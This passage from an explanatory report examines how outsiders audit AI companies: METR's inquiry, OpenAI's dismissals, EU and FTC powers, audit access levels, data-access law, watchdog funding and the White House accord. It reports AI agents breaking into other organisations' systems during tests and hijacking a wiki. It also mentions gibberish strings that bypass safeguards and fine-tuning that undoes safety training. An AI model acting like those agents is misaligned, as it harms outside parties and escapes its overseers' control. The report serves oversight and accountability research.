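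Heavy redaction would matter less if there were an agreed test that a model could pass or fail, because METR could then report the result without the evidence. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no such test exists. Companies do not make standard safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. METR's conclusions are therefore expert judgments, and readers have to trust them without seeing most of the evidence.

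Inviting outside investigators can uncover incidents even before they begin their analysis. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found no other case as serious.

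### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers disagree about what role contact with METR played in the dismissals.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not explain what they had done. Korbak wrote that he was told he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments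 to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

These accounts are partly compatible. Someone whose job is to talk to outsiders can break a confidentiality rule while doing that job, especially if the rule is vague. OpenAI has not said what information was involved, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the breach was serious or an excuse.

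The effect on future inquiries depends less on who is right than on how employees react. METR's investigators had spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and thought their openness had helped. Employees who have seen colleagues dismissed without knowing exactly why are likely to be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. The three researchers wrote that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

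### An allegation from public documents

Watchdogs can compare a company's conduct with its published promises without being invited to. SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish a safety framework and follow it. In February, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' commitments, alleged that OpenAI had broken this law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

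OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high. The Midas Project argued that, at this level, the company's framework required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring these safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but did not think this model had that ability.

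OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. The state attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The allegation left the public with a dispute over what one passage meant, and neither side had the authority to settle it.

This kind of oversight is cheap, and the company cannot redact it. But the Midas Project could check OpenAI only against OpenAI's own rules and had to largely trust the company's assessment of the model's abilities, whereas the attorney general could ask for the tests behind that assessment. A developer can also avoid such allegations in future by making its framework clearer and less demanding.

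### What public authorities can demand

Public authorities began to use stronger powers in the autumn of 2026. In October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, and it planned to demand documents from METR. A civil investigative demand compels the recipient to hand over documents or give testimony before any lawsuit. The FTC uses these demands to investigate possible violations of the law, which was not the purpose of its earlier orders on chatbots and children. A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a court to enforce the demand.

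The European Commission started from the AI Act's duty to report incidents. Providers of the riskiest general-purpose models have 15 days to report a serious incident, and only two days for the most severe (Fortune, 2026). In September the Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about another case, in which agents had hijacked a German wiki, but would not say when the report had arrived. Without the date, nobody outside the Commission and OpenAI could tell whether the company had met the deadline.

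The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that by mid-October the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

Members of the US Congress had less success. Two Democratic representatives, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer. As members of the minority, they could not subpoena it. Ryan promised hearings if the Democrats won the House of Representatives, which they did in November, so he may be able to try again when they take control in January 2027.

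The FTC and the Commission could obtain records that METR could not, including records from outside the dates OpenAI chose for METR's review and internal emails showing who knew of the early warnings and what they did about them. The FTC could take testimony from employees, who would be legally required to answer, whereas employees spoke to METR with a manager's permission. Neither authority would have to let OpenAI edit its conclusions to get access again. The Commission could also order changes and impose fines, while METR could only make recommendations.

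The Commission may be unable to use these powers on the most important evidence. The Next Web reports that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that supplied most of the attacking agents, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a minor part, is on public sale. If those lawyers are right, the Commission could demand access to GPT-5.6 Sol but not to the research model.

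Legal powers also do not guarantee that the public learns more. The FTC generally has to keep what it obtains through civil investigative demands confidential, and it can close a case without explaining what it found. METR published a long, detailed account within six weeks of OpenAI's admission. That summer, the public could learn more about how the agents had behaved from invited outsiders with limited access than from any authority.

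An authority that obtained all of OpenAI's records would still have to make sense of them. The tests in July involved tens of thousands of agents, and METR's investigators struggled with 1,300 transcripts even though AI did most of the reading. The Commission's small AI safety unit would probably need outside experts, and some of the few people who have done this work are at METR and Redwood.

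## What can outsiders see?

Watchdogs can prove only what their access allows, and they usually have to rely on what is public, what an AI company agrees to show them and what they can get without its agreement.

### Levels of access

| Level | What an outsider gets | What this can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public outputs | Answers, images or decisions that anyone can look up | That a harm has happened, and how common it is in public | What happens in private use |
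| Black-box queries | Answers to the tester's own inputs | That the system can fail in a particular way | Whether other failures exist, what causes them and how often users meet them |
| White-box inspection | The model's parameters and internal calculations | Hidden abilities, some causes, better evidence that a fault is absent | How people use the system, and what the company knew |
| Documents and staff | Training data, internal tests, usage records, interviews | How often a harm occurs, who knew and why they acted as they did | Whatever the company did not record or does not hand over |

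An outsider can have some kinds of access without others. METR's investigators at OpenAI had transcripts and interviews but could not run the main model.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that querying a model can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out. A chatbot accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so testers have to guess which ones matter. They are likely to miss failures triggered only by strange inputs, such as a string of apparent gibberish that bypasses a model's safeguards. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

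Outsiders also learn little about the causes of a model's behavior by querying it. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a weapon, the refusal may come from the model's training or from a separate filter that blocks the answer. A user cannot tell which, but the difference matters if someone steals the model and runs it without the filter.

With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of searching by trial and error. The auditor can also train a copy of the model further, which can expose abilities that the developer hid but did not remove. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training.

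Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' political views. An auditor limited to queries can only try many conversations and look for pandering. With white-box access, the auditor can also check whether the model's internal calculations contain any sign of whether a user is conservative or liberal. If they don't, the model can hardly adjust its answers to the user's politics. Finding no such sign is better evidence that the chatbot doesn't pander than a run of unbiased answers, though the auditor's method might have missed it, and the researchers acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

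The fourth level, "outside-the-box" access, lets auditors see what the developer has already tested, so they can concentrate on the gaps. It can also help them trace a harm to a decision that somebody made.

The case for black-box testing is better than the title of their paper suggests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it produces concrete evidence about the system and shows how it would behave in practice. The two papers are compatible, since a minimum can be necessary without being enough. ProPublica's test of Facebook's advertising menu and the *Gender Shades* audit needed only black-box access because they set out to show that a failure existed, but a company that wants to prove its model safe has to show much more.

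Companies have an interest in limiting auditors to the lower level of access. According to Casper and colleagues, Google told EU legislators in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Several of the paper's contributors worked for Apollo Research, an evaluator that would benefit from wider access, but that interest does not affect whether the paper's technical points are correct.

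Developers' best objection to white-box access is that a leak could expose trade secrets or put a dangerous model in the wrong hands. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run white-box tests on the developer's premises, or remotely through an interface that never releases the parameters. There are precedents for trusting outsiders with sensitive access. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites, and financial auditors handle secrets under contracts and professional rules. Some developers publish their models' parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can inspect them. African evaluators, for example, often have to get that computing power from others.

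### Why rare harms are hard to count

Even outsiders with full access to a model's parameters cannot tell how often it harms people, because that also depends on what people ask it. The evidence of harm is in the company's usage records.

Suppose that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of every 10,000. If p is the chance of a harmful answer in one conversation, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1−p)ⁿ. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one case needs to bring that down to 5%:

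n = ln(0.05) / ln(1−0.0001) ≈ 30,000

The number of conversations needed to detect a harm is roughly three divided by the harm's rate, so a harm that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many. If the harm occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations, a company that logs 100 million already holds about 10,000 cases.

Suppose the tester completes all 30,000 conversations and sees one harmful answer. This shows that the harm occurs, but the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 5,400 to one in 1.2 million, using a 95% range. Across the company's 100 million conversations, that means between about 80 and 19,000 cases. To estimate the rate to within 10%, the tester would need nearly four million conversations. Even finding no harmful answers in the original 30,000 would be compatible with up to 10,000 cases.

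All of this assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, which is the hardest condition to meet. Outsiders do not know how many users are 14 years old, or what they type late at night after weeks with the same chatbot. Testers can find a harm much faster by trying to provoke it, but then their success rate reflects their skill rather than how often ordinary users encounter the harm. CCDH could sample Grok's images because they were public, but most chatbot conversations are private.

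Someone also has to recognise the harmful answers. If the software that sorts the conversations wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, the tester's 30,000 conversations will produce about 300 false alarms and three real cases. The company's 100 million would produce a million false alarms, so it can have 10,000 real cases in its records without knowing about them. The company can improve its software, check samples by hand and compare the results with users' complaints, but outsiders can't do any of this without the records.

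### Ways round missing access

Watchdogs have several ways to get evidence that a company has not offered, and each produces a different kind of distortion.

Test accounts show what a system does to an invented user. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal set up more than 100 automated TikTok accounts and gave them interests, which they expressed only by lingering on certain videos. One account lingered on sad videos, and its feed was soon almost entirely about sadness and depression. TikTok objected that real people have more varied interests than a bot. That is a fair criticism of any estimate of how many users have such a feed, but the experiment showed that the system could produce one.

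Donated data comes from real users. For a study published in 2021, the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns on internet policy, asked volunteers to install a browser extension and report YouTube videos they regretted watching. More than 37,000 people installed the extension, and volunteers sent in 3,362 reports, 71% of them about videos YouTube had recommended. But volunteers decided what to report, and people who install such a tool probably differ from other viewers.

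For chatbots, Wenting Zhao and colleagues built a much larger collection, *WildChat* (2024), of about a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their chats. A harm that occurred once in 10,000 conversations would appear about 100 times, enough to reasonably estimate its rate among those users. But people who know that researchers will read their conversations may not confide in a chatbot about suicide, so the collection could miss the most important conversations.

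Scraping means using software to copy public web pages in bulk. It avoids the problem of volunteers selecting themselves, but it cannot reach anything private. Companies can also block the software or change their pages, and some have sued.

Freedom-of-information laws generally apply to public bodies, so they expose a company's product only where a government uses it. ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores it analyzed from the Broward County sheriff's office through a records request.

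Leaks can reveal what a company knew or intended, as the leak of Meta's chatbot rules did. But journalists cannot plan for leaks, and they see only what the source could take and chose to pass on.

### The closing of data tools

Researchers once got much of their data on social media from the companies themselves, through application programming interfaces (APIs) that let software request posts in bulk. Twitter was the most studied social network because its API was open, according to *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024). Researchers therefore knew most about the network that was easiest to study, which was not necessarily the one that did the most harm.

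Twitter ended free API access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Wired reported that Twitter's new packages for large users would start at $42,000 a month. Meta offered a replacement to academic and nonprofit researchers, but most commercial newsrooms, which had used CrowdTangle heavily, could not get it. TikTok has an API for researchers, but *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi 2026) calls it "mysteriously incomplete and buggy".

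Privacy is a respectable reason for companies to be cautious about sharing data with researchers. In 2018, the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. But Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, points out that companies that call their data too sensitive for researchers regularly sell it to customers. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports her remarks from a conference in Hamburg.

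Gardener (2026), in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*, reports that an expert taskforce in Britain concluded in September 2026 that researchers still faced significant barriers to the data they needed. Boutopoulou, the taskforce report's lead author, asks who will be able to check whether the protections for teenagers in Meta's August settlement work. Meta will have the data to check, but people outside the company may not.

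### A legal right to data

Before the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), researchers' access to platform data depended on companies' voluntary initiatives, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) describes Article 40 of the Act as creating the first legal right for independent researchers to get platform data in the public interest.

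The right applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, generally because at least 45 million people in the EU use them each month. The Commission had designated 28 by the end of August 2026. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, a broad category that includes illegal content and threats to elections, fundamental rights, public health and children. A company that breaks the Act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

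Article 40 gives researchers two routes to company data. Under Article 40(12), they can ask for data that is already public, such as posts and how many times people have shared them. Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by a regulator can request internal data, such as records of what users saw and which posts the company removed. Weller writes that researchers also want data from companies' own experiments on their users. The line between public and internal data is still unclear. Verfassungsblog (2025), a site on constitutional law, gives the example of a Facebook post shared with only a few friends.

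The detailed rules for internal data took effect at the end of October 2025. *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, from the Croatian regulator HAKOM, explains that researchers apply through a central portal, disclose their funding and commit to publishing their results. They can apply to the regulator in their own country, which gives an opinion, or directly to the regulator where the company has its European base. The regulator where the company is based makes the decision, and for most of the large platforms that is Coimisiún na Meán.

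If the regulator approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" for the data. The company can then ask for changes, go to mediation or challenge the request under Irish law, according to the law firm Matheson. Researchers may eventually get the data through an API or in a secure environment, and they can lose access if they break the terms.

### How requests have fared

Goanta and Iamnitchi applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Their team consisted of two computer scientists and a lawyer from two Dutch universities. The Commission was already investigating TikTok over election risks. The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026 because it had failed five of the seven conditions.

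Goanta and Iamnitchi admit that some of the faults were their team's own. They failed to prove that they worked for their universities because they sent documents in a language that the Irish regulator could not accept. They also prepared the application like one for a research grant, although it was a legal case that a company might challenge in court. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officers and security staff from the start. Unlike a large university, a small campaign group probably doesn't have such staff.

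Their refusal took almost four months, far too long for a sudden harm such as the Grok images. This procedure is better suited to studying gradual effects, such as how a feed affects teenagers over a year.

By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In mid-September, Weller said that none had yet been approved. But earlier that month, Vermeulen and Lemoine had written in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, was already using its access to investigate Google. The group's own account, from the week the rules took effect, mentions only a request for data on how many people still visit websites after seeing Google's AI Overviews. Even if AlgorithmWatch has since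 received the data, one success in almost a year would be a slow start.

Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that the national authorities have limited resources and that most of the burden falls on Ireland. Watchdogs need a capable regulator to get data under Article 40, so they cannot use that right to make up for a weak one. A country that copied Article 40 without paying for staff to assess applications would give its researchers very little data.

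Requests for public data have moved faster, but the results depend heavily on the company. According to Bruns's conference notes on Snurblog, X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. But approval is a poor measure of access if the API then leaves out some of the data.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA, partly because X had obstructed researchers' access to public data. The fine also covered X's misleading blue check marks and its inadequate archive of advertisements. AliExpress avoided a similar decision by making binding commitments. These cases may persuade other companies to answer requests for public data, but neither case tested the newer right to internal data.

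### Who qualifies

Researchers who want a platform's internal data under the DSA must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can keep the data secure. They do not have to live in the EU. A university team in Nairobi could therefore apply, but only to study risks to Europeans. The DSA would not help the team find out what the same platform does in Kenya.

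Weller and Verfassungsblog describe the route to internal data as open only to academics. AlgorithmWatch, which is not a university, understands it as open to non-commercial research organisations, so the decision on its request matters to other campaign groups. The route to public data is wider and explicitly includes researchers at nonprofits.

Neither route gives journalists a right of access as journalists. A nonprofit newsroom might argue that its investigation counts as research into a systemic risk, but a commercial newspaper would struggle to show that it is independent of commercial interests. Reporters can work with a university team, but the team has to control the data and do the research it described in its application. Hartmann and colleagues want the EU to give investigative journalists and campaign groups their own access. The strongest argument against this is that internal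 data can include intimate details about millions of people, and a newsroom may be less able than a university to protect them.

The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot in that category (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). The DSA's stricter duties will apply to it from January 2027. Researchers may then be able to ask OpenAI for figures that 30,000 test conversations cannot supply, such as how often ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice.

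How far the right will reach is uncertain. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has about 159 million users in the EU, but Vermeulen and Lemoine note that ordinary chats do not necessarily involve a web search. They think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but no one has yet tested that argument. The route to public data will help less than it does with social networks, because most ChatGPT conversations are private.

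### The gap in the AI Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers an AI system only if it is part of a very large platform or search engine. Software that ranks job applicants may affect thousands of people even if only a few hundred employers use it. The EU's AI Act treats such software as high-risk but, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, gives researchers and campaign groups no right to examine the software or its data.

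Outsiders cannot demand access under the AI Act for their own investigations, mainly because the Act follows the model of product safety law. The manufacturer tests its product and keeps technical documents, which the authorities can inspect. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. This helps outsiders choose what to investigate, but it is far too general for an audit like the one that found abuse images in LAION's dataset.

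Hartmann and colleagues propose amending the AI Act to give outside auditors access to data and models, at least for high-risk systems. In the United States, Deborah Raji proposed that the FTC use its own powers to obtain data for certified outside auditors (Stanford HAI, *Radical Proposal*, 2021). An independent board would certify the auditors and set standards for their work, which would reduce some of the worries about careless handling of data.

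Requiring audits without guaranteeing access to data does not close the gap. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an independent audit for bias. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) reports, based on interviews with auditors who worked under this law, that they struggled to get the data they needed, even though the employers were their clients. The researchers could identify only about 20 employers in the city that had published an audit.

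## Who pays for outside scrutiny?

Even a watchdog with good access needs money, and its funders may prefer some findings to others. New York's hiring auditors, for example, are paid by the employers they examine. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment with factories in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to give the state's pollution regulator a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the regulator had to recertify auditors every two years and could strike off those who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, although taking all the required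 measurements at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors probably skipped measurements and made up the results.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half of the plants at random and, for two years, changed the rules for them:

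- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so it could not shop for a lenient one.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, averaging 45,000 rupees, whatever pollution they found.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

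The researchers ran much of this scheme and paid the auditors from funds raised for the study. The regulator notified the plants, received the reports and kept its power to punish violations.

At plants under the old rules, auditors reported that about 85% of pollution readings were within the legal limits, but when the colleges repeated the measurements, only 56% were. The gap of 29 percentage points is a rough measure of false reporting, and it shrank to about 5 points under the new rules. The old reports also put a suspicious share of airborne particle readings, 73%, just below the limit, while the colleges found only 19% there and 59% above it.

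Some firms audited plants under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations where the new rules applied. These firms were more accurate when a bad report would not lose them a client and somebody might check their work, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits how the regulator used its powers. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where readings were less than one and a half times the limit. The exact size of the reduction is uncertain, because a few extremely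 dirty plants under the old rules account for part of it.

Gujarat's regulator was short of reliable information but willing to punish. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants. Accurate audits gave it the information it needed, so the auditors complemented the regulator. If it had never punished anyone, the plants would have had little reason to clean up, even with accurate reports.

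The researchers could not separate the effects of the four changes, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also warn that the results might weaken over time, for example if the colleges began colluding with the auditors.

### Who funds AI watchdogs

Most watchdogs that study AI rely on gifts and grants instead of fees. METR names the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street among its supporters. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. METR announced the grant in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), along with plans to develop tests of whether AI systems can act autonomously and to help companies and governments run them.

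Governments also pay METR. Britain's AI Security Institute is a donor, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), donations paid for its first risk report on the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. One researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors AI agents for misbehavior. The donations also let METR hire researchers, a chief operating officer and policy staff.

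Other organisations depend much more on a single donor. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures trends in AI, publishes every donation of $70,000 or more. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026, on top of almost $12 million since March 2025. Some of the earlier money was for specific purposes, including $2.7 million for a public tracker of data centres.

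Grants to journalists are far smaller. The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that supports reporting, has offered fellowships of up to $20,000 for investigations of AI. That can cover travel, records requests and a few months of a reporter's time, but not a permanent team.

University researchers rely more on public research councils, sometimes combined with company money. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation and Amazon began jointly funding research on fairness in AI. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler criticised the arrangement in *Nature* as part of an industry effort to shape the rules for AI. The foundation replied that it alone chose the winning projects. That separation resembles Gujarat's central pool. A company that pays for research without choosing the researchers has less power to reward friendly ones, though it could still decline to renew the programme.

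Companies also give watchdogs computing power. METR takes no money from AI companies, but Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of OpenAI's free credits in their six-day inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. That is the value of 20 of the Pulitzer Center's largest AI fellowships. OpenAI also let them use its models faster than it usually allows. Credits cannot pay a salary or enrich anyone, so they are a weaker temptation than a fee. But without them METR would have had to raise the money quickly or analyse far fewer records, and the next company it investigates may not be as generous.

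### Do funders shape the findings?

Critics have accused AI-safety donors of steering attention towards possible catastrophes and away from harms such as discrimination. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding Horizon, a nonprofit that placed AI policy fellows in Congress and federal agencies. The critics in that story feared that lawmakers would hear too much about human extinction and might pass rules that protected the leading developers from competition. Horizon denied promoting any particular policy.

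A donor can influence a field by choosing whom to fund, without asking anyone to change a finding. Epoch AI's list shows how much one grantmaker can do for one organisation. But donors have different interests, and the Ford and MacArthur foundations have supported work on algorithmic discrimination. The size of the grants is evidence that safety donors can expand research on the subjects they care about, but not that they have distorted the results.

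Some donors also have financial ties to a company under scrutiny. Three investors in Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021, have since helped pay for watchdogs:

- Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is one of the main donors behind Coefficient Giving.
- Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, supplies most of the money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends for grants, including grants to METR.
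- Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, co-founded Schmidt Sciences.

They may have sold or given away shares since then. METR refuses donations made or directed by employees of leading AI developers, but its public summary of the rule does not mention investors. The rule has become stricter. In an earlier post, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She also acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

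METR replies that independent funding lets it choose the most promising research and helps keep its work accurate, and that it discloses conflicts it cannot remove. Its harsh review of Anthropic's risk report is some evidence that these investors have not bought its approval. But outsiders cannot tell whether a review would have been harsher with different donors. In Gujarat, researchers could measure the bias because the colleges repeated the auditors' work, but no one has repeated METR's reviews.

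The evidence that technology companies influence researchers is more direct, though much of it is circumstantial. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined computer science professors at four leading universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. This shows how common the ties are, but a professor who accepts a grant may still criticise the company that gave it.

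In 2017 the think tank New America parted with Barry Lynn and his team of anti-monopoly researchers after he publicly praised a European fine against Google. Google and Eric Schmidt's family foundation had given New America more than $21 million. Its president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, said Lynn had to leave because he had not been open with colleagues, and Google denied any part in the decision. The timing supports Lynn's suspicion of Google's influence but does not prove it.

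Around the start of 2025, it emerged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of advanced mathematics, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch said its contract had kept it from disclosing the funding earlier, admitted that it should have been more open, and reported that OpenAI had agreed not to train models on the problems. Readers needed to know about the arrangement to decide whether to trust OpenAI's score on the test.

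Company funding does not always prevent researchers from criticizing the company. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, funded *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), which repeats complaints that a Google standard for communication between AI agents lacked basic privacy safeguards. But one critical passage is weak evidence of a funder's tolerance, and there is no record of the projects that researchers never propose for fear of losing a grant.

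### When the money stops

The Stanford Internet Observatory, whose study led LAION to withdraw its dataset, began in 2019 with a $5 million gift from Craigslist founder Craig Newmark. In June 2024, six months after that study, journalists reported that Stanford was dismantling the group. Its founding director had already left, and the university had not renewed its research manager's contract. Stanford denied that it was closing the Observatory and said that work on child safety would continue, but acknowledged that the founding grants would soon run out. Lawsuits and demands from Congress had also made the group expensive to defend.

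Newmark had also promised $20 million in 2018 to start The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigated technology companies with its own software and data analysis. In 2024 The Markup became part of CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that mainly covers California. The Markup kept its name and its reporters gained the support of a larger organisation, but the United States lost an independent national newsroom devoted to this work.

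A founding gift can pay for ambitious work that no regulator would have started, but it usually lasts only a few years. Governments can also withdraw funding, whether from an inspectorate or from researchers, and in April 2025 the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants for research on misinformation. But a legislature that closes an inspectorate has to make a public decision about a legal duty, whereas nobody has a duty to continue a watchdog's work when its donor loses interest.

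Watchdogs in poorer countries are especially exposed to funding cuts because much of their money comes from abroad, so those that make up for a weak state may depend on a foreign government's budget. In 2025, the US government cancelled most of the programmes run by its aid agency, USAID, and closed the agency. Reporters Without Borders, citing a USAID fact sheet, reported that the agency had supported 6,200 journalists and 707 news outlets in 2023. Probably few of them specialised in AI, and there is no good count of the AI investigations that ended because of the cuts, but an outlet that cannot pay its reporters is unlikely to investigate a company's algorithm.

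Faveri and colleagues describe similar pressure in North America. They write, without giving figures, that many corporate funders reduced or ended their support for civil society groups in 2025, and that foundations became more cautious as the Trump administration challenged some of their grantees. As evidence of the effects, they note that most of the warnings about Google's standard came from people inside the AI industry. They suggest that funding cuts and exclusion from decision-making bodies may have "hollowed out" civil society's expertise.

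### The White House accord

Fees from the companies being examined are a more dependable income than gifts, and they will soon pay for much more outside scrutiny. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on AI safety. AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) notes that the text is under 400 words and has only four substantive points. One of them is that each company should have an outside auditor.

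*Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* (Singh, 2026) describes the auditor's task as assessing whether a company's systems for controlling and monitoring its AI work as intended. A committee of the company's own board receives the auditor's reports. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law later.

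On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have "minimum internal standards" for their controls by 31 January 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). An auditor may therefore start work a month before the company has settled what the auditor should check. The companies will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on their compliance by the end of January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

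| | Gujarat's old rules | Gujarat's new rules | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | The company |
| Who sets the standard | The law | The law | The company |
| Who receives the report | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | A committee of the company's board |
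| Who checks the auditor's work | The regulator, in theory | Engineering colleges | Nobody named so far |

The accord has fewer safeguards than the system that failed in Gujarat. A plant there had to meet a legal limit it had not written, and its auditor's report went to an authority that could close the plant. The six companies may choose excellent auditors and publish the findings, but nothing announced so far requires them to do either.

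### Can private auditors do the job?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for a private auditing industry. It argues that companies should not assess their own work, and that the public should not have to rely entirely on governments having enough expertise, staff and flexibility. It proposes that for-profit and nonprofit auditors with access to confidential information examine whole companies, including their security, internal use of AI and decision-making.

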